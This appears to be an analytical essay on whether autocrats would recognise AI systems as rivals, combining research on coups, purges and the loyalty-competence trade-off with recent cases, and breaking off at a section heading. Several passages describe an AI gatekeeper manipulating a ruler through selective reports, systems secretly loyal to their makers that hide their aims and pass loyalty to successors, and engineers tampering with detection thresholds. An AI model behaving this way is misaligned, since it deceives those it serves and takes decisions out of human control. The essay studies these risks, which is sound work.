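# Would an autocrat recognize an AI system as a rival?

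## What autocrats fear and how they judge whom to fear

An autocrat is a ruler whom free elections cannot remove. Some autocrats share power with a party or a group of officers, while in a personalist dictatorship one person controls appointments and policy. Every autocrat depends on a ruling coalition of officials, officers and relatives whose support keeps the ruler in power. These people are also the best placed to remove the ruler, so autocrats work hard to identify which subordinates might turn on them. Some autocratic governments now plan to hand part of those subordinates' work to artificial intelligence. An AI system has no relatives in the army and no hometown following, so it is unclear whether a ruler would ever see one as a rival, meaning a person or system that could displace the ruler or make decisions in the ruler's place.

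### How autocrats lose power

Between 1946 and 2008, regime insiders removed far more dictators than popular uprisings did. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means in that period, excluding natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Of the 303 whose manner of exit was clear, insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Svolik calls any removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so the category includes both Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the overthrow of Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah by officers two years later.

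A second dataset shows much the same proportion. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) covers leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, democracies included, and details how leaders fell from 1919 on. Soldiers, other government figures and internal power struggles account for 334 of the 501 forced exits in its table, or two-thirds. Popular protest accounts for 31. The two datasets count many of the same exits after 1946, so the second is only partly independent evidence.

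Losing office to domestic opponents is dangerous, so a ruler who misjudges even one general may not get a chance to correct the mistake. Goemans and colleagues found that 93 percent of leaders who left by the normal rules suffered no punishment in the following year. Of those whom domestic opponents forced out, only 19 percent escaped punishment, while 43 percent went into exile, 18 percent went to prison, and 20 percent were killed by their successors or opponents.

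The insider threat has shrunk, though. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014) extended Svolik's data to 2012 in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*. They found that coups accounted for about half of autocrats' exits from power in the 1960s and 1970s, but under 10 percent in the most recent decade studied. The share ousted by revolt rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War, and to one in four between 2010 and 2012. These shares include peaceful exits, so they are not comparable with Svolik's 68 percent. More recently, Frantz told Swissinfo in *How do autocracies and dictatorships come to an end?* that protests have kept growing more frequent but also fail more often.

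The threat from crowds is hard to separate from the threat from insiders. When protest spread across Romania in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu fell because the army stopped using force against the population. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026) report in *Mass Mobilization and Incumbent-led Regime Changes* that the yearly chance of a regime's own leadership changing the political system is below 2 percent in ordinary times and 3 to 5 percent in the year after a mass mobilization. Some of those changes are concessions and others are self-coups, in which the sitting leader grabs more power, so the finding supports only a loose claim that crowds often act through people already at the top.

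The most powerful autocrats rarely fall to insiders. A foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died after a stroke. Svolik argues that this is because such rulers had already eliminated every threat from their own coalition. If that is right, these rulers faced few challenges from insiders because they had acted on their suspicions, so the lack of challenges is weak evidence about whether suspicion was needed.

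### Why loyalty is hard to read

Autocrats and their allies can't rely much on each other's promises. As Svolik points out, a dictatorship has no independent authority that could hold them to an agreement, and disputes can always be settled by violence. An aide who swears loyalty may break the oath later, or may already be plotting and sound just as sincere.

A ruler's own power makes it harder to learn what subjects think. Wintrobe (2012) observes in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of a 1998 book, that neither force nor money can give dictators "the minds of their subjects". People who fear punishment do not criticize. The dictator's dilemma is that the more a ruler frightens people, the less the ruler learns about what they think, and the more reason the ruler has to feel insecure.

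*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a small mathematical model. In the model, a popular ruler always receives public support, and an unpopular ruler receives it with a probability that rises with repression, because frightened people cheer anyway. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ruler starts with a 40 percent chance of being popular. In a mild regime, where a discontented public would cheer one time in five, cheering raises that chance to 77 percent, which is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2). In a harsh regime, where a discontented public would cheer nine times in ten, cheering raises it only to 43 percent, so the ruler learns almost nothing.

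Ceaușescu is the standard example here too. Tens of thousands of Romanians cheered him in Bucharest's Palace Square in 1968. When party officials assembled another crowd there in 1989, it jeered, and the video shows that he plainly had not expected it.

The model concerns the general public, but its reasoning also applies to ministers and generals, probably with more force. They have more to lose than ordinary citizens and more practice at saying what the ruler likes to hear. Some regimes reduce the problem. Svolik argues that regular meetings under formal rules, such as those of China's Politburo Standing Committee, let a dictator and the dictator's allies see more of what the others are doing. A ruler who has dismantled such bodies lacks this source of information.

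### Markers, false alarms and missed rivals

Rulers cannot observe intentions, so they rely on markers, which are observable traits they take as evidence that someone may be a rival. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews 2021) proposes one marker, which is whether a person entered the top ranks together with the dictator when the regime began. Members of this founding group bargained for their offices when the dictator needed them. They filled their ministries with subordinates who owe them their jobs, and they know their fellow conspirators well enough to judge who would join another conspiracy. These advantages show what a person could do rather than what the person wants, but rulers seem to treat ability as a sign of intent.

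The founding group's advantages gave its members an independent power base, meaning followers, troops, money or offices that a person would keep without the ruler's favor. This is the first of four markers that matter for the question of AI. Two of the men whom Xi Jinping brought down had reached top posts before he became leader. *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, by Goldring and Matthews, recounts that Zhou Yongkang had run the party commission for political and legal affairs, and that General Xu Caihou had been a vice chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces.

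Autocrats also treat popularity as a sign of a potential rival. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) gives the classic case of the beloved general who wins the ruler's war and is then better placed than anyone to start a coup.

An autocrat's relatives are natural allies, but they can also be threats because they are natural successors. Kim Jong Un had his uncle Jang Song Thaek executed in 2013. In Saudi Arabia, King Salman dismissed Crown Prince Muhammad bin Nayef, who was the main obstacle to the king's own son succeeding him.

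The last of the four is contact with foreigners. Goemans and colleagues mention Mohammad Mossadeq in Iran and Salvador Allende in Chile as leaders whom domestic forces overthrew in coups that another country reputedly or demonstrably arranged. Neither was an autocrat, but such coups work against autocrats too.

Any marker will sometimes mislead. A false alarm occurs when a ruler takes a loyal aide for a rival. A missed rival is a real one whom the ruler takes for loyal. How far a marker helps depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the sign appears among rivals than among loyal aides. Suppose a ruler has 100 senior aides, 5 of them rivals, and that 3 of the 5 rivals have a personal following in the army, against 19 of the 95 loyal aides. That is 60 percent against 20 percent, a likelihood ratio of 3. The chance that an aide with such a following is a rival is then:

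3 / (3 + 19) ≈ 14 percent

So a fairly good marker raises the estimated chance that someone is a rival from 5 percent to 14 percent. A ruler who removes everyone with a following in the army will remove 19 people who are not rivals and still miss 2 who are. A sign with a ratio of 1 is useless, and applause in the harsh regime described above has a ratio of only about 1.1 as evidence of popularity.

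The absence of a marker is also evidence, though weaker than it may seem. In the same example, 78 aides have no following in the army and 2 of them are rivals, so learning that an aide has no such following lowers the estimated chance of rivalry from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. How much the absence of a marker should reassure a ruler depends on how often rivals lack it. Rulers can judge this for human aides from centuries of precedent, but they have no comparable record for software.

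When judging which cabinet members are a threat, a ruler can suspect fewer harmless people only by missing more real threats. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes the same tradeoff in the predictive systems that autocracies use on their populations. A low threshold for suspicion flags harmless people and causes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats.

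A ruler's threshold for striking depends on how much harm would come from missing a real threat and how much from a false alarm. In the model of Gehlbach and colleagues, a ruler with a large repressive apparatus loses little by striking, and so strikes even when there may be no threat. That would suggest a very low threshold in the harshest regimes. But the model leaves out that a ruler who strikes a useful subordinate on a false alarm loses that person's work. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off: able subordinates are also the most dangerous, and a ruler who keeps only harmless people ends up with a badly run state. Gunitsky, who developed the argument with the security technologist Bruce Schneier, thinks AI appeals to autocrats because they hope to get competent work from something that will not conspire.

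### Noticing, judging and acting

To remove a rival, a ruler has to notice something, judge that it points to a rival, and act on that judgment. Each step can fail on its own, and it is easy to mistake one failure for another.

A ruler cannot notice a potential rival if the relevant information never arrives. This danger is greatest when the potential rival is a gatekeeper, an aide who controls which information and people reach the ruler, because a gatekeeper can withhold the reports that would alarm the ruler.

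A ruler's judgment fails when they have the facts about a threat but read them as harmless. A minister who takes on more and more decisions might be building a power base or might just be hardworking, and a tired ruler has good reason to prefer the second explanation.

An attempt to remove a suspected rival can fail even when the ruler is sure of the threat, and the strongest suspects can be the hardest to remove. A purge is the forced removal of a member of the ruling coalition, with or without further punishment. Goldring and Matthews cite research by Jun Koga Sudduth, who found that dictators are more likely to purge military elites when retaliation is less likely. In *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, Matthews describes two successive choices. The ruler first decides whether to demote the target or expel them from the regime. After an expulsion, the ruler decides whether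 to leave the person alone or impose exile, prison or death. The Saudi leadership stripped Crown Prince Muhammad bin Nayef of all official positions in 2017 and arrested him on a charge of treason in March 2020.

A ruler's inaction is therefore weak evidence of trust. An aide may keep a post for twenty years because the ruler trusts them, or because the ruler suspects them but is afraid to act. Statistical studies of who gets purged have the same limitation, since they record only the cases in which a ruler acted.

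### AI systems in the place of aides

An AI system becomes relevant here when it does work that a trusted subordinate would otherwise do. It might advise the ruler on appointments or war, or act as a gatekeeper by deciding which reports and warnings reach the ruler. It might also be a group of AI agents that run whole offices. AI agents are systems that act by themselves over many steps, using software, accounts or money.

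Parts of this already exist. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records across more than 150 state databases and flagged 8,700 officials for suspected embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials or slightly more. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that autonomous agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

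A system in such a position could become a rival without having any ambition. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might work directly against the ruler. But even if the system works as its developers intended, a ruler who approves whatever it recommends is no longer making the decisions. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that autocracies are much more vulnerable to this than democracies. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president would still have to contend with Congress, the courts, the state governments and the press. An autocracy has fewer such obstacles, so its protection depends heavily on whether the ruler recognizes the danger.

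There are three views on whether an autocrat would recognize an AI system as a rival. One is that the autocrat would not watch the system, because it shows none of the signs rulers use to identify dangerous people. Another is that the autocrat would become suspicious, but of the people behind the system, such as the small staff of engineers and data scientists that, in Gunitsky's account, AI still needs. The third is that rulers already regard AI as a possible rival but may be unable to act against it because they have come to depend on it.

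## The case that an AI system would go unwatched

The argument that an autocrat would leave an AI system unwatched starts with Harari's claim, in the Spotmedia interview about his book *Nexus*, that a system would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual" to take over an authoritarian state. He says that a Roman emperor or a Soviet premier could always end up as the puppet of his own subordinates, and that an autocrat who hands too much power to AI systems runs the same risk.

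A ruler's paranoia is about people, so an AI system could exploit it, even though paranoia ought to make the ruler harder to fool. Software that drafts the ruler's intelligence summaries could make a loyal minister look dangerous just through its choice of reports. Each time a minister fell, the ruler would rely a little more on the summaries.

Harari thinks this sort of takeover is far more likely than a robot rebellion. In a transcript on archive.tw, he says the only thing still missing is for "the people higher up" to trust the algorithm enough.

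Harari does not say there why a ruler would trust an AI system, so the rest of the case is inferred from political science. An AI system would show none of the usual markers of a rival, so a ruler might trust it with more than any minister ever got. However, the models of how dictators choose their aides are about human beings.

### Why rulers prefer weak aides

"Dictators and Their Viziers", by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, presented the first formal model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. (A vizier was a chief minister at a Muslim court.) One of the two explained the trade-off in a 2013 Moscow Times article, *why yes men are so incompetent*, saying that competent subordinates tend to recognize the leader's weaknesses and switch sides.

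In the model, the danger comes from an enemy outside the court who wants the vizier's help. An able vizier is better at telling which enemies are strong enough to win. To illustrate why this matters with invented numbers, suppose that half of these enemies would win with the vizier's help, the other half would lose even with it, and none could win without it. Staying loyal is worth 6 to the vizier. Joining an enemy who wins is worth 10, and joining one who loses means death, which counts as 0.

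A vizier who can't tell strong plotters from weak ones expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 from treason, which is less than the 6 from loyalty, so this vizier always stays loyal. A vizier who judges plotters correctly four times in five expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 from joining one who looks strong, and so betrays the ruler whenever such a plotter appears, which is half the time. The two viziers are equally selfish, and the second is more dangerous only because that vizier can better judge when treason is likely to succeed.

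Harsher punishment helps less than one might hope. With these numbers, the ruler would have to lower the value of failure to −10, far worse than death, to keep the able vizier loyal too. A ruler might do that by threatening the vizier's children.

To a ruler who thinks along these lines, an AI system seems to offer ability without the risk of treason. It could judge plots better than any vizier, and a plotter couldn't bribe it, since it can't enjoy a province or a chest of gold. But treason in the model doesn't require greed. A vizier only has to prefer some other outcome to the ruler's survival, and a misaligned AI system easily could. Such a system would be the worst vizier in the model, because it would betray the ruler only when betrayal would succeed. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* points out that "You can't send an AI to the gulag", so the ruler couldn't use terror to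 keep it loyal either.

The Moscow Times column calls the original a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts. Such a model can explain why a ruler would be tempted by an AI vizier, but it isn't evidence that any ruler has reasoned this way.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, derives the same trade-off with a different model. In each period, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and that choice determines the ruler's chance of surviving. The subordinate also does another job, such as running economic policy, and the ruler decides whether to hire someone competent or incompetent at it. A subordinate who is out of work may find a post again under the next ruler. Competent subordinates have better prospects there, so they lose less when the present ruler falls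 and have less reason to prevent it. Rulers who care about economic results therefore hire more competent subordinates and fall sooner. Rulers who give more weight to the future, or who gain less from competence, hire more incompetent subordinates.

An AI system has no career to protect or future employer to impress, which also makes it look like the perfect subordinate. A more careful ruler might notice that it could serve a successor more easily than any official could, since whoever seizes power can keep the system running with all its records. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* makes a similar argument about armies. An army can betray a dictator without staging a coup, just by failing to fight off an uprising, and dictators fear competent armies mainly because these often survive a change of regime intact. A ruler would recognize this problem more easily in a general who had served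 the last three presidents than in software that runs the payroll.

Egorov and Sonin's original model considers only an enemy from outside, not an aide who wants the throne. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, previews a model of this aide. The ruler first decides whether to have a right-hand man, who may attempt a coup unless the ruler shares enough of the spoils of office to make one unattractive. An incompetent ruler may have to share too much for any deputy to be worthwhile. This was apparently true of Idi Amin in Uganda, who had no regular deputy and often served as his own minister of defense. Most rulers settle for a deputy of middling ability, like Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov. Only a very capable ruler, such as Kemal Atatürk in Turkey, can take on a very capable deputy.

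A ruler doesn't have to give an AI system a share of the spoils. Its engineers might want one, but they are people, and rulers know how to watch people. So even a ruler like Amin could safely use a brilliant assistant, provided it was software. If that is right, the rulers least able to trust anyone have the most to gain from trusting a machine. A later model by Egorov and Sonin suggests the same. Repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes of losing power, which leads the ruler to put still more weight on loyalty over competence. The most repressive rulers would then have the least competent staffs, so they would have the most use for an aide that seemed both loyal and able.

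In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Victor C. Shih* (2022), the political scientist Victor Shih describes rulers who choose weak subordinates instead of trying to judge loyalty. Shih explains that a dictator doesn't know how power is distributed among the elite. Only an open conflict would reveal it, and by then it would be too late. Promoting old followers doesn't solve the problem, because a follower who becomes powerful enough can take over. The dictator can instead build what Shih calls a coalition of the weak, made up of people who could not win such a conflict. Some are junior officials with few connections. Others are senior officials whose grave past errors leave them open to charges of wrongdoing.

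Mao Zedong built a coalition of the weak in his last years. After the party congress of 1969, his chosen successor, Lin Biao, had a great deal of control over the military. Shih (2022), in *Realizing the Coalition of the Weak*, recounts that Mao had cultivated veterans of the Fourth Front Army, a force in disgrace since the 1930s, and could credibly threaten to replace Lin's followers with them. When Lin fled in September 1971, Mao did so. In UC San Diego's *Coalitions of the Weak*, Shih says that dozens of these new commanders had the label "counter-revolutionary splittists" in their files. They kept obeying Mao as he grew sicker because he could have truthfully charged them with treason against the party at any time.

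An AI system looks weaker than any of these generals. It has no network, and the ruler needs no compromising file on it because the ruler can have it switched off, or at least believes so. In the past, rulers who wanted helpers without a following turned to eunuchs, slave soldiers and foreign guards. The closest living comparison may be Wang Huning, a member of China's Politburo Standing Committee who spent most of his career as a think-tanker and has, in Shih's words, "an exceedingly small elite network". In 2022, Shih counted Wang as the only committee member who fit the profile of the weak official. Like Wang, an AI adviser would appear to supply ideas and command nobody.

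Shih's weak officials govern badly because they carry out the dictator's wishes whatever the consequences and don't dare to build up the agencies they run. An AI system seems to be as weak as these officials without governing as badly, but a ruler who has filled the state with weak people has removed anyone who might stop the system. Deng Xiaoping and his fellow veteran Chen Yun promoted inexperienced technocrats who never challenged them. According to China Leadership Monitor, those technocrats were later unable to fight back against Xi Jinping. Officials who couldn't resist an ambitious colleague would be unlikely to do better against software that had the ruler's full support, and few would volunteer to tell the ruler that it had become a problem.

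### What a missing marker is worth

Rulers can easily misread the evidence and find an AI system reassuring because it lacks the usual markers of a rival. In an illustrative case, a ruler has 1,000 aides, of whom 100 are rivals. Some marker, perhaps a personal following, appears in 80 percent of the rivals and 20 percent of the loyal aides. Of the 740 aides without it, 20 are rivals, so the ruler is right to lower the estimated chance that such an aide is a rival from 10 percent to about 3 percent.

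Now suppose the ruler is considering 1,000 AI systems and again starts from a 10 percent chance that any one of them is a rival. No AI system has a personal following of this kind, whether it works as intended or not. All 100 rivals and all 900 harmless systems lack the marker, so the chance is:

100 / (100 + 900) = 10 percent

The ruler has learned nothing, so the ruler's suspicion should not change. A ruler who applies the habit formed with human aides to the AI system will lower that suspicion to 3 percent anyway.

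Checking more markers makes the mistake larger. Suppose there are four independent markers, each as good as the first. A human aide who shows none of them has about a 0.04 percent chance of being a rival, or 1 in 2,300. The chance for the AI system is still 10 percent. Real markers overlap, since a general with a loyal army is often popular as well, so four clean results should reassure a ruler less than this. But a ruler who checked all four would still misjudge the AI system by more than one who checked only one.

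The starting figure of 10 percent is arbitrary for software. The calculation shows only how much the absence of a marker should change a ruler's estimate, whatever the starting figure.

A good objection to this case is that a following in the army is a means of taking power as well as a sign of danger. A general without troops can't stage a military coup, and neither can a program that controls no soldiers or weapons. So a ruler can infer from an AI system's lack of a following that it is unlikely to stage one. But that doesn't rule out the danger Harari describes, in which the ruler stays in the palace and the system makes the decisions. A gatekeeper needs no troops for that. A ruler who checks whether the system could overthrow the government may get an accurate answer and still miss this other way of losing power.

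The calculation also depends on rulers judging software by the checklist they use for people. They might instead treat an AI system like a foreign-built radar, leaving technicians to look for back doors, and never check it for the markers.

### The charges against Jang Song Thaek

The claim that an AI system would show none of the usual signs of a rival can be tested against a real list of accusations. North Korea's official news agency, KCNA, published such a list on December 13, 2013, the day after the execution of Jang Song Thaek, Kim Jong Un's uncle by marriage. AP's *NKorean statement on execution of leader's uncle* puts the English version at 2,700 words, and North Korean Economy Watch's *DPRK insists Jang purge will not lead to economic policy change* (2013) reprints the text. The table shows which of the main charges would fit an imagined AI system that advises a ruler and runs offices.

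| Charge against Jang | Would it fit an AI system? |
|---|---|
| Stood up unwillingly and clapped half-heartedly when Kim rose to a senior military post | No. A system attends no ceremonies, and it can praise the leader as warmly as the leader likes. |
| Took at least 4.6 million euros from secret funds in 2009, gambled abroad and handed out pornography | Hardly. Hidden accounts are possible for an AI agent that handles money, but the vices are not. |
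| Obstructed the choice of Kim as successor | Yes, if the ruler asked it for advice on heirs and it favored someone else. |
| Gathered disgraced officials around him and promoted a favorite for decades | In part. A system that screens appointments could favor certain people, though it would look like a statistical pattern. |
| Presented himself as the leader's equal, while followers called him "No. 1 comrade" | In part. Officials might revere the system, but it would not appear beside the leader in photographs. |
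| Stopped a factory from putting up a mosaic of earlier leaders, and had a monument to Kim's letter placed in a shaded corner | Yes. A system that allocates building materials could turn down a monument to save money. |
| Let subordinates put his word above party policy and disobey an order from Kim | Yes. Officials might follow the system's instructions when these conflicted with the ruler's. |
| Took control of inspection bodies and had the final say on the structure of ministries, on trading units and on allowances | Yes, though the ruler may have assigned it exactly this work. |
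| Had coal and other minerals sold "at random" and sold land in a trade zone to a foreign country for fifty years | Yes, if AI agents negotiate contracts. |
| Planned a coup with army officers close to him, intending to become premier | Not in this form. It has no old comrades in the army and can't hold the office. |
| Expected foreign governments to recognize his new government, and sided with the country's enemies | Yes, if a foreign company built it or can update it. |

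The claim that an AI system would show no signs is too strong. The charges that don't fit it are mostly about manners, vices and friends, while those about taking over decisions fit it rather well. The latter also show that at least one dictatorship already has words for that offense.

It is less clear whether a ruler would apply those words to software. KCNA complained that Jang had taken over the inspection bodies in defiance of Kim Jong Il's arrangements, whereas an AI system would probably take them over by the ruler's own decree. Jang also massively enlarged his department's staff, turning it into what KCNA called a "little kingdom". A department that hands its work to software is likely to shrink, so an official who watched for growing payrolls would record the AI system's expanding reach as a saving.

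Another weakness of the list as evidence is that KCNA published it to justify an execution, and the charges may have had little to do with what turned Kim against his uncle. Sino-NK's *Parsing Those Thriced-Cursed Acts of Treachery* (2013) interprets the tribunal as an attempt to give the killing some procedural legitimacy and raises the possibility that the clapping was a pretext. Nobody had publicly remarked on the clapping when it happened. The coup plan comes from a confession that the security ministry says it obtained from Jang. UN News' *DPR Korea* cites a UN expert's observation that Jang was reportedly arrested, tried and executed within five days.

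Outside observers offered other explanations. 38 North's *North Korea* (2013) places the purge in a series of dismissals by which Kim removed the elder guardians his father had appointed. If that was the motive, Jang's real offense was having standing that didn't come from Kim. An AI system that the ruler had personally installed would not be at risk for that reason, though one inherited from the previous ruler might be.

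North Korean Economy Watch, citing the *Asahi Shimbun*, reports that Tokyo, Seoul and others believed a struggle over concessions had set the stage. This explanation is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI would go unwatched, because it suggests that a ruler doesn't have to spot a dangerous subordinate alone. People who lose money to that subordinate have a strong reason to point out the danger. If AI agents took over the coal trade, the officials who used to profit from it would look for evidence against the system, even if it showed none of the ruler's markers. Their complaints would help only if they reached the ruler, and they might not if the same system also sorted the ruler's mail.

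## The case that suspicion would fall on the people behind the system

A ruler who heard that an AI system had taken over the coal trade would probably ask who was behind it. On this view, rulers see software as someone's tool, so they would look for the engineer who could have altered it, the minister who paid for it or the foreign company that can switch it off. The system's lack of the usual markers of a rival would then matter much less, because its makers often have several. A founder may be rich and famous, and many good engineers have worked with foreigners.

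### Digital praetorians

Gunitsky and Schneier gave the fullest version of this argument in Foreign Affairs in 2026. They think AI tempts autocrats because software can watch officials more closely and also replace them. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors do not exist, and was pleased that the police would never search their homes. An invented anchor will also never walk onto a live news broadcast with an antiwar sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did on Russian state television in 2022.

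But AI systems need a small staff of engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain them. Their work is too technical for the ruler to judge, so the ruler depends on a smaller group that is harder to check. Gunitsky and Schneier call these people digital praetorians, after the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors and later auctioned the throne.

The engineers have power because they control what the ruler sees. They decide which information to pass on, which threats the system flags and, indirectly, whom the police arrest. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might get such warnings through software, and engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay them by a few hours. They wouldn't need to attack the ruler themselves,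 just as Nero's guard only had to abandon him for a rival.

Tampering of this kind could pass for routine maintenance. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, officials repeatedly tighten the threshold for suspicion in China's predictive systems and then abruptly loosen it. If thresholds change that often, it would be hard to tell whether an engineer had loosened one to protect a conspirator or to reduce false alarms.

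Some invented numbers show how automation changes the risk. Suppose 1,000 informants each send the ruler one report, and 2 percent of them are disloyal. About 20 reports are false and the other 980 are honest. Now suppose ten engineers run a system that produces all the reports, and each engineer again has a 2 percent chance of being disloyal. The chance that at least one of them is disloyal is:

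1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 percent

So the ruler will usually be better informed than before, but has an 18 percent chance of employing someone who could falsify everything. That figure assumes that one engineer can act without the others noticing. A ruler could reduce the risk by making the engineers check each other's work, though they might then conspire.

Until machines can make arrests, a ruler who automates surveillance may still depend on policemen as well as engineers, and has to worry about both. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that a regime that sees more still has to enforce its decisions, and the henchmen who do that can shirk, defect or disobey.

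Gunitsky has since added that most autocracies can't build advanced AI and will have to rent it from abroad. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will run the United Arab Emirates' flagship AI project, a giant data center in Abu Dhabi, under American law. Even in China, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build the leading models.

A foreign supplier might reassure a ruler at first because it has no local following, which is also why Gulf monarchs have hired foreign guards. But a foreign guard often has no protector except the ruler, whereas an American company answers to the most powerful state in the world. Renting an AI system from abroad may therefore make a palace coup less likely while giving a foreign government more leverage over the ruler.

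### Systems that secretly serve someone else

Engineers who built a system to serve someone else from the start would not have to tamper with it day by day. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar call this a secret loyalty in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Such a system would appear to serve the law or its official users while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group.

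They compare such a system to a human spy, but it could do far more damage. A government's whole AI workforce might derive from a few compromised systems, and systems that help design their successors could pass the loyalty on.

Officials or foreign adversaries might arrange this, but Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk. A chief executive who had replaced the staff with obedient AI systems could do it without any other human knowing. A ruler could then investigate every remaining engineer without finding anyone who was involved.

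The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as military planning and hacking. The evidence that systems can hide their aims until they can act on them comes from proof-of-concept demonstrations, and no government is known to have fallen this way. But the argument also predicts that secret loyalties will be hardest to detect where a developer is technically far ahead of the people inspecting its work. Most autocracies that rent AI from abroad would be that far behind the developer.

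Davidson and colleagues also warn about AI systems that are openly loyal to a single leader, the kind an autocrat would want to buy. But a system secretly loyal to its maker would also obey the ruler in ordinary times. Obedience would therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the ruler could learn almost nothing from years of good service about which kind of system was running the ministry.

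### How regimes treat engineers and founders

If rulers regard the people behind AI as dangerous, their treatment of those people ought to show it. Russia's government seems to have feared mainly that such people would leave. When IT specialists began to flee after February 2022, the Kremlin gave tech workers deferments from conscription, subsidized their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. When Putin ordered mobilization seven months later, the government granted IT workers waivers.

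An AI system needs only a few engineers, but Gunitsky argues that a regime offers such broad benefits because it has to keep all of them. It can't know in advance which engineers it will need, and it can't train replacements quickly. This is good evidence that the regime depends on its engineers but weaker evidence that it suspects them, because a ruler who might well pay generously to keep a suspect happy would also pay to keep a valued specialist.

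China has also restricted travel by people who work in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that China had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta. Contact with foreigners is one of the usual markers, but in these cases officials apparently feared that China would lose secrets, people or a company, not that anyone would use AI against Xi Jinping.

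Beijing seems to have treated Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, more like a rival. In October 2020 Ma gave a speech in Shanghai criticizing China's financial regulators. Within two weeks they had halted what was expected to be the largest stock market debut in history, that of his payments company, Ant Group. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in spring 2021, and Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023. By February 2025 he was back in favor and sat in the front row at Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs.

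Ma had a fortune, a large public following and a company that handled payments for hundreds of millions of people. These ordinary markers explain well enough why the government acted, and AI had little to do with it. More generally, according to Fortune (2026), the party officials and military officers who control the state fear that a new business class will force its way in and dilute their influence, and a dictator who lets that happen risks losing their support. A founder whose systems ran half the government would presumably alarm them at least as much as one who ran a payments app.

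There is good evidence that autocrats watch technology founders and try to hold on to engineers, but much less evidence that any autocrat has feared the danger Gunitsky and Schneier warn about, a plot carried out through an AI system.

### The June 2026 cutoff

Rulers have a more concrete reason to worry about foreign suppliers. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards.

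Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the Commerce Department had acted through a letter to one company and had made a new claim, that giving someone access to a model counts as an export. On June 26 a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos, and Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organizations that defend critical infrastructure. The controls ended on June 30.

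The practical damage was probably small. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) notes that Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week. Few governments can have come to depend on it by then, and the company's other models stayed available. But a ruler whose ministries relied on one of the two models would have lost it overnight for 18 days, with no clear explanation and no means of appeal.

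The best-documented reactions came from democracies. In India, where some government agencies had received early access to Mythos that same month, Pratyush Kumar of the AI company Sarvam said that anyone relying on technology with "external control loops" had to accept being vulnerable. Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* also quotes calls for India to build its own advanced systems. ABP Live's *America's AI Kill Switch And The Quest For Digital Sovereignty* reports that American officials later assured India that they would not arbitrarily end access they had granted. It adds that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the restrictions excessively nationalist.

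Autocrats at least heard the news. WAM, the UAE's state news agency, reported it the next day in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models* (2026). It is less clear whether they drew the same conclusion. Three months later, in *AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, Haefner (2026) complained in an Abu Dhabi newspaper that too many executives choose AI models without asking who ultimately controls them. Haefner was writing about businesses, and rulers are more suspicious than most executives. Still, if Haefner is right, some buyers did not ask who controls the system even after a well-publicized cutoff.

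### What watching the engineers would miss

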